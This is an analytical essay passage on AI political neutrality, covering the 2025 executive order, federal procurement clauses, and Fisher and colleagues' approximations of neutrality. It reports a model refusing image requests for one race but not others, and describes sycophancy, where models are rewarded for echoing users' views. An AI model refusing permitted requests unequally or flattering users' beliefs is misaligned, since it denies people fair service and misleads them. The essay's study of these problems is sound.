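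The order's supporters can point to actual failures. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, one major model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in its images because its training put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The first case misrepresents history, and the second is unequal treatment on any reasonable definition. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from answers that put ideology ahead of accuracy.

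Supporters can also defend the mention of DEI. Lawmakers often name the abuse that prompted a law, and the words "such as" make DEI an example, so a right-wing dogma would violate the principle too. The order covers only what the government buys, and it is fairly ordinary for a buyer to demand a neutral product. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. Vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgements through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so a company could keep a rule that the administration dislikes as long as it disclosed the rule.

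Critics can reply that the order's definition of DEI combines very different things. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which no truthful model should do, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can test claims about these concepts, and they disagree about some of them. A government that lists such concepts as part of a dogma takes a position in the dispute over which ideas are ideological.

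The two principles can then conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks, "Do employers treat applicants with typically Black names worse?" Field experiments with matched applications have often found that such applicants get fewer replies. A truthful answer would report this, and might mention unconscious bias as one proposed explanation, along with doubts about how well tests for it predict behaviour. A vendor worried about its contract might remove the explanation. The order has no rule for which principle comes first, although truth-seeking should presumably prevail on a factual question.

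One way to test the order's neutrality is to reverse its politics. If a later president kept the wording but replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism" and listed border security and the traditional family among its concepts, many supporters of the 2025 order would probably see the new version as an attempt to push models to the left. They could answer that no leading model had distorted history in the name of Christian nationalism, but one had in the name of diversity. That is a reasonable ground for naming a problem, but it does not justify including contested scholarly ideas in the order's definition of DEI.

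### How agencies applied the order

The budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025. The guidance repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put the principles into new contracts, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. It does not bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there too.

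Agencies judge compliance mostly from the vendor's documents. At a minimum, Vought required an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. An agency that needs more can ask about system prompts, content filters and training that affects factual accuracy, or request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. Vought did not mention rater guidelines by name. A company could probably meet the minimum without showing the government its instructions to raters, although those instructions are some of the best evidence of its aims.

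The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took three attempts to turn the principles into a contract clause. The first draft was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the second. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* covers the final version, issued on 28 September 2026.

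| Document | DEI named as a dogma? | What vendors must do about neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Build in no hidden ideological judgements on purpose |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | No | The same, with documents as evidence |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | The same, but without an exception for judgements the user prompts or can see |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Follow both principles, with written notice and a chance to fix violations before termination |
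| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

Under the order, a model may write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. The March draft lacked this exception, so, read literally, it would have prohibited a developer from training a model to do that.

Contractors objected to the June draft for practical reasons. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of contractors that sell other companies' models as saying they "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data company, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. These objections are about who should be responsible for neutrality, and they would apply even if everybody agreed on what it meant.

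Other critics thought the December guidance was too weak. Hickok (2026) complained that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. This criticism is compatible with the earlier one, because a vendor that grades itself with a test it chose can easily report success, and even an honest vendor can't guarantee what a model will answer next.

The final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change, saying it reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias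 but objected that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials could label content ideological and refuse to work with a company that produced it.

The clause therefore combines two kinds of neutrality, because it requires efforts from the vendor but lets the government test the model's answers. A vendor could make every reasonable effort and still lose business because its model failed a test. Whoever writes that test must decide what counts as ideological and where the centre is, and in the March draft GSA reserved the right to keep its methods secret. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another critic of the earlier drafts, thought officials could still use the shorter version of the clause to pressure a vendor, but had less room to do so.

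The Defense Department kept closer to the order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported its instructions on 23 October. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the instructions include both principles and give contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to violate them. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase. Such a notice can concern a single answer, which is poor evidence of a lean.

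### Approximations of neutrality

If complete neutrality is impossible, a developer can still choose which parts of it to keep. Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole model, and one to all the models people can choose from:

| Approximation | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines | Useful information |
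| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no answer | Clarity, and sometimes relevance |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Brevity, and some protection against false balance |
| Output transparency | The model labels a one-sided answer as biased | The neutrality of the answer |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats users and comparable political topics alike | Answers that fit the individual user |
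| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Exposure to other views |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's biases | Any direct reduction in those biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leans compete | The neutrality of each model |

OpenAI's instruction to describe several viewpoints comes closest to reasonable pluralism, an idea from Rawls. The weak point is the word "reasonable", which Rawls deliberately left vague.

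Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 gave biased answers about 21 percent of the time. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and GPT-4o gave them 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent, so it mostly treated these rights as open to debate.

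Whether Claude's behaviour was a fault depends on whether a model should be neutral about human rights. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective. The classifications are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators 75 percent of the time on a small sample.

### Swapping the sides

A developer can test for uniform neutrality with paired prompts, which make the same request with the sides swapped. This doesn't require defining a political centre or deciding which side is right.

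This standard covers only part of what people want from a neutral model. A model passes if it refuses both requests, or if it flatters politicians of both parties. Fisher and colleagues note that a model can be consistent in this way while each answer remains biased.

Some requests have no fair counterpart. Truthful lists of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's criminal convictions will differ, because a New York jury convicted Trump in 2024 and Biden has no convictions. A grader that required equal length or tone would reward a false answer. Swapping the political side of a request works best when the user asks for an argument, praise or a joke, because the user has chosen the side and the facts do not require different treatment.

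### Letting users choose

Customisation gives each user more control over a model's politics, so the developer doesn't impose one lean on everybody. This fits the idea that people should be able to live by their own values. Fisher and colleagues compare the mirroring version to a therapist who repeats a patient's thought back without judging it.

The drawback is that users may hear mostly what they already believe. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, so ratings from users would reward a model for agreeing with them. Such agreement, usually called sycophancy, can make people more certain without giving them better reasons, and two neighbours who ask the same question about immigration may get incompatible accounts of the facts.

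A developer can limit the damage in two ways. It can require an explicit choice, as OpenAI now does in its Model Spec, so that a passing mention of church or union membership doesn't change the answers. It can also let users choose the values but not the facts. A conservative assistant could then argue for lower taxes while reporting what a tax cut would cost. The second way requires separating facts from values, which is hardest on the topics people most want to customise.

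Competition between models with different leans is a larger version of the same idea. Users could compare several models or pick the one they prefer, as readers can in a country with both left-wing and right-wing newspapers. Fisher and colleagues thought in 2025 that such a market did not yet exist because most models leaned liberal. Even if it develops, many people will use only one model and may not know its politics.

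### Publishing the instructions

A developer could also admit that its model isn't neutral and describe its lean. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks the lean down by type, such as economic and social, and lists possible sources, including the training text and the people who gave feedback. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages, because a model's position depends on local politics. It is still an open question who should decide what goes on the label.

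Publishing the rater guidelines would provide evidence of the developer's aims, which no test of the answers can establish, whereas a label describes only the model's measured behaviour. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, but outsiders could still criticise specific guidelines, such as an instruction to look for "woke ideology" or a list of topics that raters must treat as settled. Publication is most useful if it includes the detailed manuals and not just a general statement of objectivity.

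Disclosing a model's political lean does not remove it. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which biased models still influenced people's political decisions when the people knew about the bias. Publishing detailed guidelines can also help users get around the rules, as OpenAI feared in 2023, and it makes a company easier to pressure. If a developer published its list of settled questions, an official or campaign group could demand that it change a specific entry.
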